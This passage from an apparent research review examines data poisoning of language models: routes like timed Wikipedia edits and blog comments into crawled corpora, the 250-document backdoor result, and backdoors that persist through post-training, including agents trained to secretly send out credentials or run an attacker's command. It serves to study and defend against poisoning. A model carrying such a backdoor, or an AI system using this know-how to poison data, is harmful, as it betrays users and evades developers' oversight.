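The Wikimedia Foundation produces the new exports of current pages from an internal table that it updates every day (*Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). The 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to these exports, because it depends on programs that copy the live articles one after another. A daily update could still pick up a false edit that is online at the time, and the foundation's description of the table includes no waiting period for moderators. The new files come with SHA-256 hashes, but these only confirm that a download is complete and unaltered, not that the articles were free of vandalism when the foundation exported them.

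Developers still build training data from these dumps. Hugging Face's *wikimedia_filtered*, part of the Common Pile text corpus, uses dumps from March 2025 and keeps only the most recent version of each page. If that version contained a false edit, the edit stays in the dataset even if someone later corrected the page. Developers can make the timing of their copy harder to guess by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which lets customers choose when to refresh it.

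In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting training data. CPO Magazine reports that the guide covers split-view and frontrunning poisoning, and describes them as methods that attackers "have been seen using". That description goes further than the evidence from Carlini and colleagues, who found no malicious case of split-view poisoning in the two datasets they searched and didn't look for past cases of frontrunning.

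A public project is now trying to feed crawlers different content from what human visitors see, which doesn't require buying a domain. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities opposed to AI, describes Poison Fountain, a service that generates poisoned code and text on request. Participating website owners set their servers to forward AI crawlers to it. The service's developer opened a Reddit forum to promote it in February 2026 and wrote more than half of the posts there. Data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions in the study. The study counted what people did and discussed, and did not measure how much of the poisoned text reached a training corpus.

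## Posting comments on other people's websites

The attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe require buying a domain or timing an edit to Wikipedia. Posting a comment under a stranger's blog article takes less preparation, and millions of pages accept comments. But the commenter controls only a few lines of the page and can't tell whether a crawler will save them. The propaganda study introduced HalfLife, an analysis that estimates how often such a comment would end up in a pre-training corpus.

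### From a comment box to the corpus

The page must let the attacker post, the comment must still be there in the text that the developer extracts, and that text must get through the filters. HalfLife multiplies the three chances:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered),

where the second and third chances apply only to what has passed the step before. The product is the inclusion probability of a comment on a randomly chosen crawled page.

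The researchers took pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and ran them through Dolma 3's curation pipeline. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% carried comments, and 71.9% of comments survived text extraction. The pipeline then applies heuristic rules, removes duplicates and scores pages for quality. The survival rates for this filtering were 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1%, which multiply to about 5.5%. The whole estimate is therefore

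0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The study's introduction gives a slightly higher figure, 0.15%.

Software can post comments in bulk, so even a chance of about one in 750 can be enough for an attack. In an experiment covered in the next section, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker posting on random pages would need to post on roughly 190,000 of them (250 / 0.0013).

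A sensible attacker, though, would choose pages that have comments, since anyone can see which ones do. For those pages, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 3.9%, so reaching 250 inclusions would take about 6,300 pages. The figure of 190,000 pages is therefore not evidence of safety, because nearly all of those pages would have given the attacker nowhere to post.

The estimate of 6,300 pages could be too high. The developers of open corpora publish their data sources and filtering tools, so an attacker could look for pages that have already passed the filters. If all of those pages passed again, the only losses would be at text extraction, and about 350 pages would be enough. This is the best case for the attacker, since pages change between crawls and the crawler may not return. The propaganda study does not establish how much an attacker could gain from knowing the sources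 and filters.

### How many pages accept a stranger's comment

In 100 of the crawl's files, the researchers found 372,883 pages with a comment system. On 84,429 of these, or 23%, visitors could post without creating an account. WordPress, the most common blogging software, was present on 85% of the pages with comments and 79% of these open pages. Every platform in the count had some open pages, but Facebook's comment system and Disqus, a commercial rival, each allowed posting without an account on only about 5% of their pages.

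According to Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), the whole crawl contains 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 files, so 100 typical files would hold about 2.16 million pages. On that basis, about 17% of pages had a comment system and 3.9% accepted comments without an account. The 3.9% is close to the 3.4% in the estimate, so an attacker who never creates an account would have about the same odds. Using 3.9% in the formula gives 0.15%, the same figure as in the study's introduction. The whole crawl would have about 84 million pages with open forms, and an attacker who needed 6,300 would use fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

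A website with a comment form may still hold a comment for a moderator or discard it as spam, and the saved page shows no sign of these checks. The researchers didn't want to harm users or systems, so they posted nothing on real websites and ran copies of WordPress on their own machines with the default settings. These copies accepted automated comments without a login, and the comments appeared in the extracted text.

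This test shows that the route works technically, but it does not measure how often real websites would block the comments. If spam protection stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would have to post on about 63,000 pages with comments instead of 6,300, which a program could still do. The estimate is also based on pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the attacker posts.

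### What the filters respond to

The filters cause most of the loss, but they also remove benign pages. They score each document as a whole, so whether they keep a comment depends largely on the article above it.

The researchers also tested whether rewording comments would help more of them survive the pipeline. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, telling it which earlier versions had survived. The comments spread misinformation, defamed public figures, or made false statements about which company had made a model. The revisions didn't significantly increase survival, so attackers may gain little from testing drafts against public filtering tools, at least when the comment is a small part of a longer page.

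The filters didn't remove comments for being false either. A comment claiming that there is no gravity in Australia passed with a quality score nearly 300 times the threshold.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* describes a broader test of curation, with text from deployed tools instead of simulated comments. One was Poison Fountain, the service that generates poisoned text and code. Three reviewers checked 158 of its texts and found broken logic, invented facts or other defects in 70% of them. Another tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with machine-generated text. The researchers ran the output through their reproductions of the pipelines behind three open corpora. These are the shares that survived:

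| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poison Fountain** | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| **Genuine technical documentation** | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| **Nepenthes, imitating web text** | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| **Unfiltered Common Crawl pages** | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The poison survived the FineWeb and C4 pipelines more often than ordinary crawled pages did, partly because only 28% of the crawled pages were in English. When a pipeline removed Poison Fountain text, it was usually because of a rule that most words must contain a letter. The poison resembles technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often.

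The filters made almost no difference for code. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, a coding model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of the poisoned code was defective both before and after filtering. This test assumed that someone had already uploaded the code to public repositories.

The large differences between columns in the table are a reason not to apply HalfLife's 5.5% to other corpora. Even the choice of text extractor has a large effect. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors on the same crawled pages and then applied the same filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived the filters did so under more than one extractor.

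An attacker therefore can't be sure that a page in one corpus will be in another. But Li and colleagues also found that developers could get up to 71% more tokens, with no loss on standard benchmarks, by combining the pages that survive under each extractor. A developer who does this would give a poisoned page three chances to be included instead of one.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

An attacker could also try to buy advertisements on other people's pages. Automated advertising networks place advertisements without asking the website's owner about each one, so the propaganda study's researchers checked whether advertisements could carry poison too. They examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts,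 and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

They then loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser that did run the scripts. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them displayed the advertisement in a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but it consisted of topic suggestions from Google and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that the website's owner approves, so those remain possible routes, though they are harder to use at scale.

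Some developers have a language model paraphrase crawled pages into cleaner prose before training on them, which is another obstacle for poisoned comments. To test which poison would survive paraphrasing, the researchers inserted four kinds into pages that had passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each page one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

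| Poison | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonsense after a trigger** | The trigger and the garbled characters | 1.2% |
| **Repetition of the user's question after a trigger** | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| **Harmful answer after a trigger** | The trigger string | 6.7% |
| **Claim that one company or product is better than another** | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a passage but drops odd strings, so it destroys most triggers of this kind and leaves most claims intact. In the third row, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents, but there is no backdoor without the trigger. An attacker who needed 6,300 pages for 250 poisoned documents would need more than 90,000 for 250 triggers to survive paraphrasing intact, but fewer than 10,000 for 250 claims. All the triggers in this test were strings, and a trigger that is a topic might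 survive as often as the claims did.

### Whether attackers can reach the data

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on poisoning often takes the attacker's access to the data for granted. The paper points out that training data is valuable and that developers often keep it private and clean it thoroughly. Its main example is Meta, which filters the crawled text for its Llama models for safety as well as quality. The paper concludes that developers usually control their data carefully, and that researchers should show how an attacker would get around this.

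Their objection is stronger for post-training data, which developers produce or commission themselves, than for pre-training data. He and colleagues acknowledge that much of Llama's pre-training data comes from the web, and a commenter doesn't need access to Meta's copy if the crawler collects the comment. Secrecy also helps Meta less with pre-training data, because an attacker who doesn't know which pages Meta uses can post comments on thousands of pages.

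HalfLife estimates that the cleaning reduces the attacker's chances by a factor of about 18. But the filters mostly check format and general quality, so an attacker can compensate by posting more comments. A safety filter like Meta's may catch a harmful answer, but it probably won't remove a polite comment that recommends the wrong product.

Researchers have since found unwanted material in real archives. *Anti-AI in the Wild* searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 and found 564 distinct documents from three websites that serve poison or crawler traps, but only 14 came from Poison Fountain. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl.

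Archived pages must also survive curation to enter a corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also searched two of the 2025 crawls in FineWeb for pages from the Nepenthes website. Common Crawl had captured 36 such pages in those crawls, and one was in the released corpus. That rate is close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that survived the paper's reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline. The sample is small, but it includes a real case of junk text passing through crawling and curation into a published corpus.

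These examples all come from people who run their own websites, so they support the later steps of HalfLife's formula but not the first. Nobody has shown the same thing happening with a malicious comment. There is now direct evidence that outsiders can reach the data in open corpora. For large commercial models, this is still inferred from similar pipelines, because outsiders can't inspect the developers' crawlers and filters. He and colleagues called for attacks designed around real data collection, which HalfLife partly provides. They also argue that later training stages dilute poison, which is a separate objection about persistence.

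### Defences against poisoned comments

Developers could remove comments during text extraction, or filter them separately from the article. Common tools already offer part of what they would need. Resiliparse, the extractor used for HalfLife, has a setting for whether to treat comment sections as main content (*HTML2Text*). Trafilatura, another popular extractor, has a similar setting and keeps comments unless the user turns them off (*Python usage*).

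Removing every comment would also delete useful ones, such as a reader's correction to a faulty recipe. It wouldn't help with forums, where visitors write the whole page, so a developer who wants a forum's advice on bicycle brakes has to accept text from strangers.

The propaganda study also suggests using provenance, or information about where a text came from. A developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or flag them for closer inspection. Only about 4% of crawled pages allow such posting, so this would affect little of the corpus. An attacker could respond by creating accounts, which takes more effort and gives the website a chance to ban those accounts.

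Another suggestion is to compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and flag new comments. Most new comments are harmless, so this can only narrow down what to check. It also requires an earlier snapshot, and about 36% of the pages in the December 2025 crawl, or 783 million, were at addresses Common Crawl had never visited before. An attacker could avoid the comparison by commenting under newly published articles.

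Website owners can lower the first factor in the formula by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments. They have their own reason to do this because spam annoys their readers. Since WordPress accounts for most of the open forms, stricter default settings there could protect a large part of the web. The propaganda study raises particular concern about languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the corpus.

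None of these measures checks whether a comment is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends that developers verify factual claims and test whether code works, but doing this automatically is difficult. In the paper's test, six language models looked for defects in Poison Fountain's output using the same criteria as human reviewers. Their agreement with the reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The reviewers agreed with one another at 0.92.

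## How many poisoned documents it takes

The estimates of how many comments an attacker would have to post assumed a target of 250 poisoned documents. That number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tried, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

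Before Souly and colleagues' study, researchers had mostly described the amount of poison as a share of the pre-training corpus, and in one experiment the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If attackers needed a fixed share, they would have to write more poison for each new generation of models, and the largest models would be the safest.

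### Seventy-two training runs

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues gave each model about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to make the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

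Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. Researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor, because it makes the model useless to whoever sets it off. It does little harm, but researchers can measure it during pre-training. They can't yet measure a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue harmful text with or without the trigger.

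The poison rate follows from the count:

poison rate = N × ℓ / D,

where N is the number of poisoned documents, ℓ is their average length in tokens and D is the size of the corpus in tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. These are the rates for the models with the standard amount of text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Rate with 100 documents (attack failed) | Rate with 250 documents (attack worked) |
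|---|---|---|---|
| **600 million** | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| **2 billion** | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| **7 billion** | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.0003% |
| **13 billion** | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

To test for the backdoor, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

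perplexity = exp(L / T),

where L is the loss on a text of T tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. Sensible prose has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise was above 200 at every size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed.

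The poison rate can't explain this pattern. In the table, 100 documents make up almost nine times as large a share of the smallest corpus as 250 do of the largest, yet only the 250 worked. Larger models learn more from each example, which might account for that result, but model size can't be the whole explanation because the extra runs all used the 600-million-parameter model and showed the same pattern. The attack failed when 100 documents made up 0.0028% of the tokens in a run with half the usual text, but worked when 250 made up only 0.0018% in a run with double the usual text.

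The loss formula suggests a reason. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they give the model no direct evidence about what should follow it. Adding a billion of them changes the model's predictions about ordinary text but hardly contradicts the few documents that do contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text. Their experiments don't show how much each effect contributes.

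The experiments didn't test any number of documents between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this backdoor could be well below 250. They also didn't test how the number of documents needed depends on the length of the poison. The attacker in these experiments writes whole documents, which a blog commenter can't do.

Such a small number of poisoned documents is hard to find by reading samples. If documents in the largest corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, the corpus would contain about 260 million. A developer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

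### Spacing and order

Souly and colleagues used less compute to study the details on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout pre-training. They took a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters from halfway through its pre-training and continued training it with poisoned data mixed in. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The attack success rate was the share of triggered continuations that changed language.

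In the experiments, the poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, depending on how many examples in a poisoned batch were poisoned and how often such batches came up. Attacks had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the poison rate. But when poisoned examples filled a larger part of each poisoned batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor.

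Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data for an attack to succeed. A gradient step is the update to the model's weights after each batch, so 50 poisoned examples in one batch contribute to only one update. If they are spread over 50 batches, they contribute to 50 updates, each calculated from weights that the earlier ones have changed. Souly and colleagues leave this hypothesis for later work to test.

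Their test with batches made up entirely of poisoned sequences is consistent with this. The model learned the German backdoor after about four such batches. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is roughly 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250, but only about four updates. The comparison is loose because the 250 documents planted a different backdoor in different models.

An attacker on the web can't choose how poisoned documents are spaced in the training data, but they will usually end up far apart by chance. If 250 are spread over 260 billion tokens, the model sees about one poisoned document per billion tokens, or one every 500 batches at Pythia's batch size.

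In the same test, Souly and colleagues also varied when the poison arrived, inserting the poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training batches. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the same. Implanting the backdoor took about four batches at each point, so the clean text that the model had already trained on gave it no noticeable protection.

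### Count and share in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then poisoned fine-tuning, where an attacker might be a contractor who supplies examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. As they increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. A formula that they fitted to the results is

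success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^N),

where n is the size of the dataset and N is the poison count. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well. This one can't be exact, since it never goes above 86%.

This test favours the attacker in one respect. The data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, which don't teach the model how to respond to a harmful request. The number of refusal examples always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The result therefore shows that unrelated data offers little protection, but a developer who added many more refusals might get a different result.

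The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at all three dataset sizes. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings therefore can't know exactly how many are needed.

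A backdoor with a more complicated effect took many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to act as a software agent that secretly sends out the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. They did 161 training runs, varying the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it usually did with about 1,000 or more. Near this boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

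Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples affects how often a backdoor fires without its trigger. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. In the latter case, the model had learned the malicious action but not to restrict it to requests with the trigger, which makes a backdoor easy to notice. This limit hardly matters in pre-training, where poison is always a tiny minority of the data.

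### Decay under clean training

The 72 main runs included poisoned documents until the end of pre-training, so they can't show how long the backdoor lasts once the poison stops. Souly and colleagues tested this by training poisoned Pythia models on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The German backdoor's success rate started near 100% and slowly fell.

The backdoors faded at different rates depending on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poison, although every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at the start was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

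In the run poisoned close to the end of Pythia's schedule, the paper describes the decay as roughly logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in clean training removes about the same number of percentage points, so steps 100 to 1,000 remove about as much as steps 10 to 100. This slow decay may be why 250 documents were enough even in the largest corpus, where long stretches of clean text separated them, but nobody has tested this directly.

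Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to discover. Just after the poisoning, some Pythia models switched to German even after strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. A defender testing suspicious strings would therefore be less likely to set off the backdoor.

When all the poison came at the beginning of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Training aimed at the planted behaviour needed fewer examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to target, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

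### Limits of the 250-document result

The poisoning faded in the decay experiments, which contradicts the claim, often drawn from these findings, that 250 documents can permanently poison any language model. Extending the findings to any model also goes beyond the evidence, since the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and none had more than about 40 training tokens per parameter.

Other backdoors work better in some models than in others. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, planted several kinds in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern across sizes. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked nearly every time in the 1-billion and 4-billion models, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped it from refusing requests. These results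 show that a model's size is a poor guide to which backdoors it will learn, though the tests didn't measure the minimum number of poisoned examples needed.

The number 250 also belongs to one undemanding behaviour. Producing gibberish requires no skill and no judgement about the situation, whereas a useful attack on an agent requires both. The counts measured so far differ widely:

| Planted behaviour | Stage | Poison needed | What counted as success |
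|---|---|---|---|
| **Gibberish** | Pre-training | 250 documents worked, 100 failed | Perplexity rose by more than 50 |
| **German instead of English** | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 examples | Over 80% of triggered answers |
| **Hidden theft of credentials** | Fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model | Usually 1,000 or more, never under 750 | At least 90% of triggered requests |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides the closest evidence on planting complex behaviour in pre-training. It tried to make an agent run an attacker's command. The main tests poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 100 million tokens. Other tests poisoned 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. At that level, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still ran the command in some tests.

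Souly and colleagues list agentic backdoors as an open problem, and ask whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible, but doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

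### When the share of poison matters

Some data contributors may not want a backdoor and may simply want to make future models worse. For them, the poison rate matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with different shares of poison, and tested them on clean text. In some runs the poison contained random characters, and in others it contained French translations of English text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design and training schedule:

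Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05. Over the range of rates that they tested, the damage roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a is 1, halving the poison rate halves the damage. If a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter. Both fitted numbers changed during training. At comparable points in training, both were higher for larger models.

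Every clean document teaches the model how English continues, so an attacker who wants it to produce random characters after ordinary text has to counteract the whole corpus. With ten times as much clean text, the attacker needs about ten times as much poison to keep the same share of the corpus. Clean documents do little to counteract a backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. This difference explains the two sets of results well, but no experiment has yet measured both outcomes on the same models while varying the number of poisoned documents and their share of the corpus separately.

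An attacker who wants to supply 0.1% of a corpus needs 155,000 documents if the corpus has 260 billion tokens and 1.55 million if it has 2.6 trillion. A project like Poison Fountain, which feeds poisoned text to crawlers, would have to keep growing with the corpora to lower the general quality of models.

### Why a fractional exponent is surprising

Halder and colleagues found that a wasn't a whole number, although a simple argument says it should be 2. Imagine a model with a single parameter θ, whose loss on clean text is a smooth bowl with its lowest point at θ₀. Training on a mixture with poison rate ε minimises

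(1 − ε) × (clean loss) + ε × (poison loss).

Near the bottom of the bowl, the slope of the clean loss is H(θ − θ₀), where H is the bowl's curvature. The poison loss adds a slope of about εg, where g is its slope at θ₀. The two cancel at the new lowest point, so for small ε

θ − θ₀ ≈ −εg / H.

Poison therefore shifts the parameter by an amount proportional to ε. But the bottom of a bowl is flat, so the clean loss rises with the square of the shift:

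increase in clean loss ≈ (H / 2) × (εg / H)² = ε²g² / (2H).

For small increases in loss, Δ is almost equal to the increase, which gives a = 2. Halder and colleagues proved this for models with any number of parameters, provided the loss is smooth enough and the clean model is at a proper minimum. If training stops before the minimum, the loss still slopes at that point, which adds a term proportional to ε, but this alone doesn't produce a fractional exponent either.

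Their explanation is that models learn partly from rare, extreme examples. Suppose that a learning method limits the influence of any one example to a cut-off τ. A low cut-off throws away useful information from rare clean examples, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high cut-off gives poisoned examples more influence, with an error proportional to ετ^γ. The positive numbers β and γ describe how quickly each error changes. The best compromise makes the two errors about equal, and squaring the result gives

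a = 2β / (β + γ),

which is always below 2. With β = 3 and γ = 1, for example, a is 1.5.

Halder and colleagues worked this out exactly for a much simpler learner, a linear regression with many coordinates in which each example gives information about only one of them. The exponent depends on how much clean data each coordinate has. In one version, every coordinate has enough clean examples to dilute the poison, and a = 1. With the same distribution of extreme examples but only a few clean ones per coordinate, a single poisoned example can dominate its coordinate, and a falls to 0.5. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage only tenfold.

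The coordinate with few clean examples resembles a trigger that no clean document contains. Halder and colleagues didn't measure backdoors, so this is only an analogy, but it may help explain why a small amount of poison can have a large effect where clean text is scarce.

The step from regression to language models is conjecture. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts as the cut-off, because the model quickly learns the directions in which the loss curves steeply, and training ends before it has finished learning the flatter ones. A fractional exponent would then require a great many nearly flat directions. They found signs of this in a 168-million-parameter model. The argument also assumes that the loss is approximately quadratic late in training, and that training happens to last about as long as the competing errors take to balance.

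The power law also need not hold for arbitrarily small poison rates, according to Halder and colleagues, who used higher rates than studies of backdoors do. Developers can't yet use it to predict how much 250 stray documents of gibberish would lower a large model's general quality.

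## Backdoors that survive clean post-training

The 250-document backdoor only had to work at the end of pre-training, while a real attacker also needs the backdoor to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues showed that a backdoor fades slowly when a model continues training on clean text, but they didn't put their models through realistic post-training.

Three teams have poisoned models during pre-training and then given them clean post-training, and each found that some effects of the poisoning survived. Two of the teams got opposite results on whether these effects persist more in larger models.

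### Four goals, one pipeline

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported the first test. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the training code of OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% as many as the full OLMo models were trained on. In the main tests, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, were poison, scattered at random. The clean post-training was supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by preference training on the same datasets.

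The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker can't know how the developer will format chats during post-training, so Zhang and colleagues wrote the poison in the formats of five other models and never in the one they used later. They gave each poisoned model one of four goals:

| Planted behaviour | How they measured it | Result after post-training, at 0.1% poison |
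|---|---|---|
| **Gibberish after a trigger** | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100, as judged by another model | Up to 100% of answers |
| **Repeating the prompt after a trigger** | Largest share of the prompt that the model repeated in ten attempts | More than a handwritten attack got from clean models, except at 604 million parameters |
| **Complying with harmful requests after a trigger** | Share of answers that a safety classifier called unsafe | No measurable increase |
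| **Preferring one product, or one false fact, with no trigger** | Whether the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative | A consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the finished model differs measurably from an unpoisoned one, so the term covers both near-total control in the first row and a moderate bias in the last. The second behaviour matters because companies often put private instructions or customer data in a prompt, and a model that repeats its prompt on command reveals them. The fourth affects every user who asks about the subject, even if no one is carrying out an attack at the time.

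According to the published version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the harmful-request backdoor in the third row failed because the models couldn't reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training. The first version (2024) had reported that the backdoor didn't persist through standard safety training. To obey a harmful request, a model has to write a coherent answer, and these models mostly rambled when the trigger appeared. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of that size. The experiment can't show whether post-training would remove this kind of backdoor, because there was hardly one to remove.

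Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison for the gibberish backdoor. A rate of 0.01%, or 10 million tokens, worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size. The backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 poisoned tokens for their gibberish backdoor, which is between those last two amounts.

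Zhang and colleagues thought an outsider could poison 0.1% of a corpus. They multiplied Wikipedia's share of OLMo's data, 4.3%, by the 6.5% of Wikipedia that Carlini and colleagues considered open to poisoning, which gave about 0.27%. The same calculation for the newer Dolma 3, where Wikipedia is a far smaller part, gives the 0.004% of documents mentioned earlier. That would be too little for most of the goals in the table as tested, but it is in the range where gibberish persisted.

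### Teaching an agent a false rule

An agent with access to a command line can do more damage than a chatbot that prints gibberish, because the computer runs the commands the agent writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes an attempt to plant a backdoor that makes such an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers trained models from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, an open corpus of filtered web pages.

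The clean post-training had three stages. The models first learned to imitate about 144,000 good answers, nearly half of them about command-line work. They then went through preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, one safer than the other, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is a made-up chat in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant answers with the attacker's command. Zhang and colleagues used this approach. A declaration is ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change, that presents the connection between trigger and command as fact. It has no chat format for a filter to look for.

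They also compared two kinds of trigger, a rare string and an ordinary one. The rare string doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The ordinary string is a file path that includes a particular company's name. An employee of that company may type such a path in a routine request, without any further action by the attacker.

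Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. After all three stages, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on declarations issued the command for 92.7% of requests with the ordinary string, compared with 3.2% for the one trained on demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

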